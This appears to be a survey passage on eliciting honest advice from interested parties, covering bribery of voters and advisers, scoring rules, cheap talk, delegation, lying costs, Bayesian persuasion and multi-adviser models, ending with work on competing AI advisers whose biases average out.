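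These offers are free because each voter's reward depends only on what the others do. A payment scored against a real outcome removes that dependence. An adviser who believes zero and reports one loses his 41,700 dollars whatever the other 19 say, because his fee depends on the flood and not on the majority. If the company promises to pay him only when the others refuse, he expects to lose the money whenever they comply, so he turns the offer down. Dal Bó reaches the corresponding conclusion for voters, that free capture disappears once a wrong vote harms the voter regardless of the collective decision. His example is a legislator whose constituents can see how he voted. That harm requires open voting, which also lets a briber check what she has bought. With a scoring rule, the city can penalise a false report without publishing it.

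Bribing more voters can cost less in total, even if no offer depends on how other people vote. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) gives an example in which three committee members each dislike a proposal by a private amount between 0 and 1, and two votes will pass it. A buyer who wants to be certain of passing it could bribe two members, but she would have to pay them 1 each, because each would know that his vote might decide the outcome. If she bribes all three, each is less likely to be decisive and will accept slightly more than 8/27, so her total cost falls from 2 to about 8/9. In general, she does best to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many members as she needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that.

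The same reasoning applies to the miners who keep a blockchain's records. Eric Budish's *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* argues that the regular payments to miners must be large relative to the one-off gain from an attack, a condition much like the one on β/v. Budish put the price of bribing a miner at what the miner would expect to lose if the attack succeeded. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) shows that the true price can be lower, because a small miner hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage. But a briber facing many small voters has to reach more of them, as *DAO Decentralization* (2023) points out for organisations governed by blockchain votes.

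Advice can't be scored against an outcome that nobody will ever observe. Peer prediction can sometimes be used instead, even when participants have outside reasons to lie. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no version that could do this, but Goel and others prove in *Infochain* (2019) that payments based on agreement between participants sometimes can. Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) that the outside incentive in Goel's model depends on the group's overall result, and that side payments between participants offset it.

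Daniel Moroz's Harvard thesis, *Economic Security in Blockchain Systems* (2026), adds a way to check the outcome. As Wüthrich and colleagues describe it, bribers try to influence the reports, participants can claim that the aggregate result is wrong, and the mechanism can then pay to find out the truth. In equilibrium it works like peer prediction. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) also relies on a threat that nobody has to carry out. It shows that if the victim of a blockchain attack can strike back in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

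### Rivals, enforcement and existing stakes

Theorem 5 allows for only one briber, who always wants a higher decision. Suppose two construction companies would each earn 5% of the city's spending, and each can offer bribes only as a share of that total spending. If one company bribes an adviser, spending rises, which makes any share the other company offers more expensive. A budget that deters each company alone therefore also deters both, as long as they act separately. If they form a cartel, they act as a single briber with a 10% profit, and the budget sufficient to deter them doubles to 10 million dollars.

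Landowners who want less spending would naturally offer to pay the experts for each dollar by which the city stays below its maximum of 130 million. This promise costs little when the experts are nearly sure of a flood, because the city will then spend close to the maximum. If landowners lose five cents for every dollar the city spends, a small bribe is profitable whenever the experts' average belief in a flood is above 0.85. The city's high minimum doesn't protect against this kind of bribe, although it makes offering experts a share of all spending very expensive.

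If both sides bribe, their efforts may partly cancel out. An online post, *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, suggests that the basic Schelling vote may be somewhat resistant to the free attack for roughly this reason. Dal Bó agrees that free capture disappears when several outsiders compete for the committee, but adds that it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. A second briber who expects to have to outbid the first may decide not to enter.

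The theorem still holds when bribes are secret, because the model already assumes that only the recipient sees an offer. But the adviser has to believe the bribe will be paid. An adviser can't sue over an unpaid bribe, and a company that already has its barrier has little reason to pay unless it expects to need other advisers later. On a blockchain, software can hold the money and release it automatically, so neither side has to trust the other. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, built three such bribery contracts for Ethereum, a large blockchain whose *validators* confirm transactions. For one of the attacks, they calculate an optimal bribe of about 34,000 dollars per validator.

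Deterring bribes does not remove the bias of advisers who already have a stake in the decision. In the flood example, the size of an adviser's lie is proportional to his own stake plus whatever the company promises him, so a promise adds as much to his lie as it would if he had no stake. The budget that deters a company from offering a cut of all spending therefore still deters it. But if each of the 20 advisers has a stake that earns him a tenth of a cent per dollar spent, the city overspends by $6 million even without bribes.

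### Loans in Uganda

Wüthrich and colleagues simulate small loans to illustrate how valuable their mechanism could be. In poor villages few people have a credit history. Their neighbours often know who is likely to repay, but may have reasons to misreport it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) mentions an earlier field study in which payments based on agreement with other villagers only partly offset the incentive to lie for relatives.

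In 2021, Wüthrich and colleagues worked with Makerere University to lend about 80 dollars each to 79 smallholder farmers in four villages. They first asked other villagers how likely each farmer was to repay, and collected 340 reports, between four and five per borrower. The average reported probability of repayment was 0.83, and 85% of the borrowers repaid in full. The study compared paying villagers for accuracy with paying them a flat amount, and lending to the highest-rated farmers with lending to everyone. It did not use the adaptive-payment mechanism.

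In the simulation, the data determine how much repayment chances vary between borrowers and how much villagers disagree about the same borrower. The simulated lender earns 20% on a loan that is repaid and loses the full amount of one that isn't, so it breaks even on borrowers with an 83% chance of repaying. It sets the size of each loan according to the average report, between a chosen minimum and a maximum of 1. The briber might be a friend whom the borrower has promised 10% of the loan. The lender sets the budget high enough to satisfy Theorem 5, and the simulation then assumes that every report is honest.

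Lending the full amount to everyone makes an average profit per borrower of 0.02 times the maximum loan, or $1.60 if the maximum loan is $80. With 500 advisers and the best settings, the mechanism makes 0.0375, or $3, after paying the advisers. With 1,000 advisers it makes 0.04, but with ten it makes 0.0186, less than lending to everyone. A less responsive decision rule makes the mechanism more profitable than lending to everyone even with ten advisers, because protecting the rule takes a smaller budget.

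Deterring bribes costs the lender money through the loans it must make as well as the fees it pays. Theorem 5 requires the decision to stay above zero, so even the least promising borrower gets a loan. In the most profitable version with 500 advisers, the minimum loan is 40% of the maximum. Lending to everyone does mean the lender always sees an outcome it can use to score the advisers, though the model assumes that people are as likely to repay a large loan as a small one. The minimum is also public, so a borrower's friend could offer a bribe only on the amount above it, as the construction company did.

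The simulation assumes honesty, so it estimates what honest reports would be worth to a lender but provides no evidence that the payments would produce them. The payments are also tiny. In the version with 500 advisers, the sufficient budget is about 1% of the largest loan, or less than a dollar on an 80-dollar loan. Each adviser would receive under a tenth of a cent for judging a borrower, and a villager who wants his brother to get the loan would lose even less by lying.

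## What one interested adviser reveals without payment

Much advice is cheap talk, meaning that the adviser receives no payment for it, however accurate it proves. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced economists' standard model of cheap talk. In this model, the decision maker knows exactly how the adviser's interests differ from hers, but she still learns only part of what he knows.

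### Why honesty fails and advice turns vague

Suppose the flood city now consults a single adviser. The right amount to spend depends on a number t between 0 and 1, called the *state*. Only the adviser knows t, and the city considers every value equally likely. The city wants its action a to equal t, where 0 stands for spending 30 million dollars and 1 for 130 million. The adviser wants the action to be t + b, where b is his *bias*. If b is 0.05, he wants the city to spend 5 million dollars more than is best for the city. The city's loss is (a − t)² and the adviser's is (a − t − b)². Both sides know everything in this setup except t.

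If the city believed the adviser, he would report 0.55 in state 0.50 and get what he wants. The city can foresee this and subtract 0.05, but then he would report 0.60. Whatever rule the city uses to translate exact reports into states, he gains by sending the report for a slightly higher state, so full honesty fails for any b above zero.

Vaguer messages can still be credible because the adviser can't use them to tell a small lie. If he can say only "low" or "high", he has to choose between two very different sums, and in most states he and the city prefer the same one. Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium, the adviser divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem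 stands.

We can find the intervals from the states at their borders, where the adviser must be indifferent between two neighbouring messages. Take a border with an interval of length L below it and one of length M above it. The city responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the two actions lie L/2 below the border and M/2 above it. The adviser's ideal lies b above the border. He is indifferent if it is halfway between the two actions, which requires

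(M − L)/4 = b.

Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it, or 0.2 longer when b is 0.05. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1 if the first has length 0.133, which puts the cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth doesn't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2.

The city spends 36.7 million dollars when the adviser says "low", 60 million when he says "middle" and 103.3 million when he says "high". The advice is vaguest about high states because those are the ones the adviser would most like to claim. The city's expected squared error is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if it had no advice and always chose the midpoint. Advice therefore reduces its root-mean-square error from about 29 million dollars to 12.6 million. If b were 0.01, the adviser could distinguish seven intervals. If b were 0.25 or more, he couldn't tell the city anything.

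Three intervals is the maximum, and the same bias also allows an equilibrium with two, divided at 0.4, with an expected error of 0.0233. There is also always an equilibrium that Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls *babbling*, in which the adviser's words are unrelated to the state and the city ignores them. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, because the adviser can't influence a city that ignores the advice, and the city can't learn anything from words unrelated to the state.

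The adviser suffers from this too. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, note that in this version of the model his expected loss always equals the decision maker's plus b². His loss is 0.0184 with three intervals but would be only 0.0025 if he could tell the truth and be believed, so he would give up his ability to exaggerate if he could.

Blume and colleagues also find that unreliable communication can help slightly. With b at 0.1, the two sides can manage at most two intervals, with an error of 0.0308. If about one message in 126 is replaced at random, they can manage three, and the error falls to 0.0300 even counting the replaced messages. In the lowest states, the adviser sends a message that the city can't distinguish from an error, so the city responds with 0.10 instead of 0.02. That response is closer to what he wants, which makes him more willing to admit that the state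 is low.

### Letting the adviser decide

The city could instead let the adviser set the spending himself. He would choose t + 0.05 every time, for a squared error of 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error under cheap talk. The city would always overspend by 5 million, but the spending would reflect everything he knows. Bengt Holmström began the formal study of such delegation in the 1970s. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a decision maker prefers delegation to cheap talk as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the example, delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk could convey any information, and it still beats deciding without advice until b reaches about 0.29.

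Delegation works only if the city accepts whatever the adviser chooses. An adviser who chooses 75 million dollars reveals that t is 0.40, and once the city knows this, it would rather spend 70 million. If he expects the city to correct him, his choice becomes a message with all the problems of cheap talk. Dessein finds that keeping even a veto usually harms the decision maker, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

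A limit set in advance does less damage. If the city forbids spending above 125 million, an adviser who knows that the state is 0.98 can no longer push spending to 133 million, and the expected error falls from 0.0025 to 0.0023. Restrictions should matter more when interests clash only in some circumstances. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) examines a workplace where the manager and the worker agree in three states and want opposite things in a fourth.

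Delegation may add nothing when the decision is yes or no. Suppose the city should build a fixed barrier if t is above 0.50, and the adviser wants it built if t is above 0.45. He recommends building whenever he wants it. On average, t is 0.725 when he recommends building, and it is never above 0.45 when he recommends against it, so the city does best to follow his recommendation either way. The decisions are the same as if the city had let him make them.

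### When lying has a cost

Advisers usually have some reason not to lie. An auditor may catch them, falsifying accounts takes work, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. In its main example, an adviser who claims x when the state is t incurs a penalty of k(x − t)². An adviser paid by the quadratic scoring rule has an expected loss of the same form, so paying for accuracy is one way to penalize lying. Kartik mentions stock analysts, whose employers want them to recommend a client's shares but may also reward them for being right.

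Let b be 0.05 again and k be 0.25. In the equilibrium that Kartik studies, the adviser's claim x in state t satisfies

x − t = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kx/b))

as long as the state isn't too high. In state 0.50 he claims 0.69. The city knows his bias and the cost of lying, so it works backwards from 0.69 to 0.50 and spends the right amount. His exaggeration gains him nothing, and he bears the cost of the lie. But he can't simply stop, because the city would take an honest report of 0.50 to mean 0.32 and spend 18 million dollars too little.

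The discounting fails near the top of the range. Except in low states, the adviser exaggerates by nearly b/k, or 0.2, so in state 0.90 he would have to claim about 1.1, but claims cannot exceed 1. He therefore claims 1 in every state from about 0.80 upwards, and the city responds with the middle of that range, 0.90. Kartik proves that some such bunching is unavoidable however large k is, though a larger k shrinks it. With k at 1, only the top 7% of states share a message.

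Even so, the city can do much better when lying is costly than under cheap talk. With k at 0.25, the city errs only in the top fifth of states, and its expected squared error is 0.0007, compared with 0.0025 under delegation. Kartik finds that at this cost or higher, talking beats delegating at every level of bias. The ceiling on claims causes all of the remaining error. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study states with no upper limit, where the adviser can always exaggerate a little more, and find an equilibrium in which he reveals every state, however small the cost of lying.

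In the bounded case, a very small k brings back a form of cheap talk. Every adviser claims the maximum, and only the costless remarks he adds carry information, as when a company inflates its reported earnings and then explains them. But even a tiny cost of lying can rule out some of the less informative equilibria. With the single cut at 0.4, an adviser in state zero gets an action of 0.20, although his ideal is 0.05. He would rather admit that the state is zero and get an action of 0, which costs him nothing because it is true. With three intervals he gets 0.067, which is closer to his ideal than 0 is, so he has no reason to deviate.

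A false report can therefore still be informative. The claim of 0.69 is untrue, but it leaves the city with a correct belief. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani reserve the word "deception" for creating false beliefs and exploiting them, which excludes both a predictable exaggeration and a deliberately vague answer. Deception in their sense requires a listener who discounts the claim by the wrong amount. Listeners who take every claim at face value are deceived, and their presence also changes what the adviser tells everyone else. Kartik shows that a chance q of meeting such a listener affects the adviser like a penalty for lying with k equal to q/(1 − q), so one credulous listener in five corresponds to a k of 0.25. The penalty is then smallest for the claim that would lead to the adviser's own ideal action if it were believed.

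The city can apply the right discount only because it knows the adviser's bias. If the adviser might be unbiased, a claim of 0.69 could be an exaggerated 0.50 or an honest 0.69. The city would respond with something in between, which would give an unbiased adviser a reason to exaggerate too. Blume and colleagues describe a cheap-talk model by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which the listener faces this uncertainty. In some of its equilibria, an unbiased adviser can reveal the state exactly, but only when the state is low enough, because an adviser with an upward bias has little reason to make a low claim.

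At the other extreme, an adviser may be unable to lie but free to keep quiet, for example if he has documents he can show or withhold. Suppose he always wants the city to take the highest action possible. If the city assumed an average state when he was silent, every adviser with an above-average state would show his documents. The city would then expect a lower state from the silent advisers, and those with the higher states among them would show theirs too. This continues until the city takes silence to mean the worst state, so it learns the state in every case, even though an adviser this biased could have told it nothing through cheap talk.

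### Paying for the message

A decision maker who knows the bias can also buy honesty without ever seeing an outcome. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, let her promise a payment for each possible message while remaining free to act as she likes afterwards. Suppose the city pays the adviser 2b(1 − r) for reporting r. He wants high spending, so this contract pays most for the reports he would otherwise least like to give. If the city believes him and acts on r, his payoff in state t is

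2b(1 − r) − (r − t − b)².

Its slope is −2(r − t), which is zero at r = t, so he does best to tell the truth.

With b at 0.05, however, the payment for complete honesty averages 0.05 in the same units as the loss, while free advice leaves a loss of only 0.0159. Krishna and Morgan prove that a contract that buys complete honesty is never the best one. If the city pays for an honest report in some high state, it must pay more in every lower state, because an adviser in a lower state could otherwise report the high state and collect both the payment and the extra spending.

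Under the best contract in this example, the city pays for exact reports only when the state is below 0.23. Above that, it pays nothing and learns only which of three intervals contains the state, with cuts at 0.29 and 0.54. The payments average 0.0031 and the remaining error 0.0094, for a total loss of 0.0125. That is about a fifth less than the loss under cheap talk, but five times the loss under delegation, so a decision maker who could credibly give up control would do better to delegate. Krishna and Morgan show that when states are uniform and losses quadratic, the decision maker should never pay for honesty in more than the lowest quarter of states. The published version (Krishna and Morgan 2008) adds that contracts help most when the bias is moderate.

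### An adviser who commits to what he will disclose

So far, the adviser has chosen his words after learning the state. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let him commit beforehand to what he will disclose. Their best-known example is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate but can't lie about what the investigation finds.

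If the prosecutor could only talk, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, and half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge understands all this but gains nothing from the investigation, because she still makes the wrong decision in 30% of cases, as she would if she acquitted everyone.

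In the flood city, by contrast, the adviser would commit to disclosing everything. His expected loss is the city's loss plus b², and b² is the same whatever he discloses, so anything that informs the city better also helps him. The prosecutor gains from vagueness because it gets him convictions that the full facts would not. Whether a decision maker should welcome an adviser's commitment therefore depends on the form of his interest as well as its size. It also depends on whether she can check that he has kept his commitment, because once he learns the state he will often wish he had promised something else.

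### How these models differ from paid advice

The theorems on unpaid and paid advice both conclude that an interested adviser will not be fully honest, but they start from different assumptions.

| Model | Adviser's interest | Payment depends on | Settled before he reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Sobel | Known | No payment | Nothing |
| Dessein's delegation | Known | No payment | Who decides |
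| Krishna and Morgan | Known | The message | The payments |
| Kamenica and Gentzkow | Known | No payment | What he will disclose |
| Wüthrich and colleagues | Unknown | The reports and the outcome | The payments and the decision rule |

A decision maker who knows the adviser's bias and can pay him can get the exact truth. She can use either Krishna and Morgan's contract or Boutilier's deduction of a known benefit, but the truth may cost more than it is worth to her.

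Krishna and Morgan do not need to observe the outcome because their adviser partly shares the decision maker's aims. He wants only 5 million dollars more spending than the city does, so he too would dislike 130 million dollars of barriers in a low state. An adviser whose stake is a fixed sum per dollar spent, as in the model of Wüthrich and colleagues, has no such limit. Without payment, he would send whichever message moved spending furthest in the direction he favours, and the city would learn nothing about his belief. Even if the city knew his stake and cancelled it with payments, he would be indifferent between all reports. Scoring his report against the outcome gives him a reason to prefer the truth. The intervals of cheap talk are therefore of little use to a city whose advisers own shares in the construction company.

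Fixing the decision rule in advance also changes how much an adviser exaggerates. If the city commits to spending exactly what his report implies, the adviser with b at 0.05 and k at 0.25 overstates by 0.04, because anything he adds to his report goes straight into the budget. When the city was free to discount his claims, he overstated by up to 0.2. But the size of the lies is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. The fixed rule has the larger expected squared error, about 0.0016 instead of 0.0007, because it makes the city act on a small lie that it could otherwise have corrected.

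The impossibility theorem still applies if a city with unknown advisers waits to see their reports before deciding how to respond, because any consistent way of responding is itself a decision rule, and the theorem covers every such rule. Waiting helps only if the city knows enough about its advisers to decide how much to discount their reports. Crawford and Sobel's listener knows enough, because she knows both the adviser's bias and how likely each state is. Their model can therefore be used to calculate her average loss, whereas the impossibility theorem gives only a worst case, because its designer knows neither.

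## Consulting several interested advisers

A city that cannot pay its flood adviser for accuracy might still ask a second adviser and compare the answers. Suppose both advisers know exactly how much the city should spend, and everyone knows both advisers' biases. The right amount can be anything from $30 million to $130 million. In this case it is $80 million, and the first adviser wants the city to spend $85 million.

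### Two advisers and one number

If the second adviser also wants 85, and the two report privately at the same time, the city can act on the lower report. An adviser who expects the other to say 80 can't raise spending by saying 90 and would lower it by saying 70, so he says 80. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, notes that this is an equilibrium but doesn't find it convincing. The advisers could meet beforehand and agree to say 85, and neither would have a reason to back out.

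The equilibrium also breaks down if advisers occasionally get the answer completely wrong. A city that hears 80 and 90 then knows that one adviser is probably mistaken, but not which one, so it spends about 85. An adviser who knows the answer is 80 can therefore get the city to spend about 85 by saying 90. Battaglini proves that when there is only one number to report, a small chance of such mistakes rules out any equilibrium in which both advisers simply state what they have observed.

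If two advisers who want the same thing speak in turn, the second will repeat the first's claim. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) shows that a decision maker who consults two experts in turn never gains from the second if both are biased in the same direction. She always gains if their biases are opposed, although one statement from each is not enough to reveal everything they know.

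To see why, suppose the second adviser wants the city to spend 75 million. The first adviser names a figure, and if the second objects, the city spends 10 million less. If the first honestly says 80 million, the second has no reason to object, because 70 million is just as far from his ideal. If the first says 84 million, the second objects and the city spends 74 million. But the first can allow for the objection by saying 95 million, and the city then spends the 85 million he wanted.

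Krishna and Morgan find that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal everything. The following rules are an illustration and not theirs. The second adviser objects by naming a lower figure, and the first then chooses between that figure and 10 million more than his own proposal. If the first has honestly said 80 and the second objects with 77, the first chooses 90, which is closer to his ideal of 85. The second dislikes 90 even more than 80, so he doesn't object to honest proposals. If the first says 84 and the second objects with 77, the first must choose between 77 and 94. He takes 77, and ends up with less than he would have got by being honest. (Proposals near the maximum of 130 need an extra rule, because the city can't go much higher.)

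These rules depend on what the city would believe after an argument that never takes place in equilibrium. If the first adviser chose 90, the city would have to conclude that 90 was right, though it would have no particular reason to think so.

Opposed advisers who report at the same time raise a similar difficulty. Honesty is an equilibrium if the city can respond to every contradiction with a decision that rewards neither possible liar. Suppose the first adviser says 90 and the second says 80. Whichever one is lying would prefer a sum between 80 and 90 to the true figure, but the city can deter both by spending 30.

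With biases of 30 million each, the city can't always respond to conflicting reports in a way that deters both advisers from lying. If the first adviser reports 85 and the second reports 75, one of them may be telling the truth. If the truth is 75, the first is lying and would welcome any decision above 75. If the truth is 85, the second is lying and would welcome any decision below 85. Every possible decision falls in at least one of those ranges, so it would reward at least one of the lies. Battaglini shows that opposed advisers can be fully honest in equilibrium only if their biases add up to no more than half the range of possible states, which is 50 million here.

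### Asking each adviser about what he doesn't mind

Many decisions involve more than one number, which can make honest advice easier to obtain. Suppose the city must choose how much to spend on barriers and on drains. Adviser A wants 4 million more on barriers and 2 million more on drains than is right, while adviser B wants 2 million more on barriers and 4 million more on drains. Everyone's loss is the squared distance between the city's plan and their own ideal. Battaglini's method works as follows.

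1. The city finds a trade-off on which each adviser agrees with it. Shifting the plan by 1 million more for barriers and 2 million less for drains takes A neither towards his bias nor away from it, because 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0. For B, the corresponding trade is 2 million more for barriers and 1 million less for drains.
2. It describes every plan as a starting plan plus some number of A's trades and some number of B's. If the starting plan is 50 for barriers and 40 for drains, and the right plan is 58 and 33, the city needs two of A's trades and three of B's.
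3. It asks A only for the number of his trades and B only for the number of his, and combines the answers.

If B truthfully answers 3, A can move the plan only along his own trade-off. A's ideal is 62 and 35, so the right plan gives him a loss of 20. If he answers 1 or 3 instead of the true answer, 2, his loss rises to 25. A therefore does best to tell the truth, and so does B.

The size of the biases doesn't matter, because the right plan is always the point on A's line closest to his ideal. In the published version, Battaglini (2002) concludes that full honesty is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. The exception is when the advisers' biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. Both advisers then agree with the city on the same trade-off, so the city has nobody to ask about the rest of the plan.

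The method also still works when the advisers make occasional mistakes, because any two answers describe a possible plan and the city never has to interpret a contradiction. But small errors can have large effects if the two biases are nearly parallel. Suppose B wants 4 million more on barriers and 2.1 million more on drains, and the city adjusts B's trade to match. If A misjudges the right spending on barriers by only 100,000 dollars, A's answer changes by two trades, which shifts the plan by 2 million on barriers and 4 million on drains.

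The city must also know the direction of each bias. Suppose A wants 5 million more on barriers, but the city and B both think he wants 4 million more. A then overstates his answer by 0.2, and the plan is off by 0.2 million on barriers and 0.4 million on drains. If his bias were a hundred times as large in the same direction, the errors would be 20 and 40 million. So the size of a bias does matter when the city is unsure of its direction.

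In the original example, A and B both want more of everything, so they have a reason to collude. If A answers −1 and B answers 6, the city spends 61 on barriers and 36 on drains, and each adviser's loss falls from 20 to 2. But if A expects B to answer 6, he can reduce his loss to 0.2 by answering −0.4. Battaglini proves that, with squared losses, no dishonest agreement between the advisers is an equilibrium. This rules out deals that depend on trust, but not deals the advisers can enforce.

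### When some plans are impossible

Battaglini's main result assumes that every combination of numbers is possible, including negative spending. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, consider a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education, and gives healthcare the rest. Suppose the budget is 100, and the right amounts are 50 for education and 40 for the military. If the right-wing analyst truthfully reports 50 for education but the left-wing analyst reports 60 for the military, the total is 110, and the policymaker has to decide what to do instead.

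She could respond by giving the whole budget to healthcare. This leaves nothing for the items the analysts favour, so neither would ever prefer it to the truth, and both can be honest however strong their biases are. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the set of possible states is closed and bounded, honesty is possible at every size of bias only if some state is the worst in both advisers' directions. In the budget example, that state is the corner of the triangle where healthcare gets everything.

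A set with a smooth boundary has no corners, so large biases rule out full honesty unless they point in exactly the same direction. If the possible plans form a disc, full honesty requires that neither bias exceed the disc's radius. The biases of A and B are each about 4.5 million dollars, which would be small enough for a disc with a radius of 20 million. If they were ten times as large, full honesty would be impossible, and every equilibrium would have a range of states in which the city's decision missed the right plan by at least some fixed amount.

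Giving everything to healthcare because two reports add up to 101 would also be a drastic response to what may be a rounding error. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore examine equilibria in which the decision is nearly right whenever both advisers' observations are nearly right. When the possible plans form a bounded two-dimensional set with a smooth boundary, this requirement rules out full honesty for any two biases that don't point in the same direction, however small they are. Under mild conditions, though, two advisers can still convey some information if their biases are not directly opposed, however large they are.

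### Evidence instead of opinions

Battaglini motivates his model with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmentalists presented information about health and almost ignored the economy, while their opponents talked mainly about unemployment in the car industry. In his model, the House would rely on environmentalists for information about the economy and on their opponents for information about health. But the lobbies were choosing which data to disclose, and a listener can learn from evidence even when the party presenting it stands to gain.

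*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) is about parties who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. As with the single adviser who had documents to show, a sceptical listener can learn everything by assuming the worst about whatever a party leaves out. To do this, she has to know what evidence the party could have shown and what it wants. In the working-paper version, Milgrom and Roberts conclude that such a listener may not need competition among the parties, and that competition is not generally enough for a listener who lacks this knowledge or sophistication.

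Consulting advisers with opposed interests can make up for a decision-maker's lack of scepticism. Suppose a trusting city plans to spend 80 million unless someone shows it evidence for another sum, and that all interested parties have the same evidence. If the right sum is 60 million, landowners who want less spending will show the city the evidence. If it is 100 million, a construction company that wants more spending will do so. The city learns the truth in both cases without having to interpret anyone's silence. If the city heard only from two construction companies, both would stay silent when the right sum was 60 million. The city would then overspend by 20 million unless it was sceptical enough to ask why neither had presented evidence.

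Advisers may also commit in advance to what they will disclose. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor's investigation incriminates 60% of defendants, though only 30% are guilty. A second prosecutor with the same aims might change nothing, because neither would want to add to an investigation that already serves them so well. A defence lawyer would add a perfect test, raising acquittals from 40% to 70%.

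Kamenica and Gentzkow later extended their model to several persuaders. Each adviser can add to what the judge learns from the others but can't take anything away. So if every adviser can run any test, no equilibrium leaves the judge with less information than one of the advisers would like her to have. If only the prosecutor can order the perfect test, the judge may not get its result, even if the defence lawyer wants her to have it.

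Full disclosure can also be an equilibrium even when neither prosecutor wants it, because if both reveal everything, neither can undo this by revealing less. Competition between advisers with the same bias can therefore produce either full disclosure or no improvement, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, study rivals who each promote their own proposal to the same decision maker by disclosing information about it. The rivals disclose more as their number grows, and in the limit of infinitely many, they disclose everything.

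### When the advisers' interests average out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which several biased advisers can serve a user as well as one who shares her aims. The advisers are AI models from competing companies. In one example, a doctor consults models that favour patients' recovery but also their own sponsors' drugs. If every relevant drug company sponsors a model, the preferences for particular drugs cancel out when averaged, leaving only the doctor's own aim.

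Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's payoff. The *convex hull* of the advisers' payoff functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition is that one of these averages, apart from a constant c, comes within ε of the user's payoff for every action and state:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + ... + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The weights w can't be negative and add up to 1, though rescaling a payoff doesn't affect the argument.

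A court case from their appendix meets this condition exactly. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent client goes free, 1 if a guilty one does and nothing for a conviction. For every verdict, the two lawyers' points add up to the judge's. The table gives the total points from three typical defendants, two of them guilty.

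| What the judge learns | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she convicts everyone | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A report that clears the innocent defendant and, on average, one of the guilty | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The truth about everyone | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor discloses nothing and the defence lawyer chooses the report in the second row, which leaves the judge no better off than if she had learned nothing. But once the prosecutor takes the defence's report into account, he prefers to reveal everything, which raises his total from 2 to 4. In the first row, the defence lawyer would reveal everything, to raise her total from 0 to 2. Whenever the judge gets less than 6, the lawyers together also get less than 6, so at least one of them gets less than under full disclosure and can gain by revealing everything. No outcome that gives the judge less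 than 6 is therefore an equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues' first theorem generalises this argument. If an adviser who shared the user's aims could lead her to her best action, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that adviser. The bound is 2ε because the proof compares two outcomes, and the weighted average may be off by up to ε in each.

Replacing the defence lawyer with a second prosecutor breaks the condition. No weighting of the two prosecutors' interests reflects the judge's interest in acquitting the innocent, and even the best approximation is off by half a point per defendant. The theorem then guarantees her only 1 point per defendant, which she would get even if every verdict were wrong. Both prosecutors can stay silent in equilibrium, leaving her with 5 points instead of 6. Adding more prosecutors doesn't improve the guarantee.

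The second theorem covers cases in which even an adviser who shared the user's aims could give her only approximate estimates of what each action is worth. It assumes that she reports her estimates honestly throughout the conversation and chooses by softmax, which makes her more likely, but not certain, to pick a better action. It also requires her information and the advisers' to overlap in a particular way. Its guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With two possible actions and a 1% allowance for conversations that don't converge, it takes 600 trillion rounds to bring just one of its error terms down to a fifth of the payoff scale.

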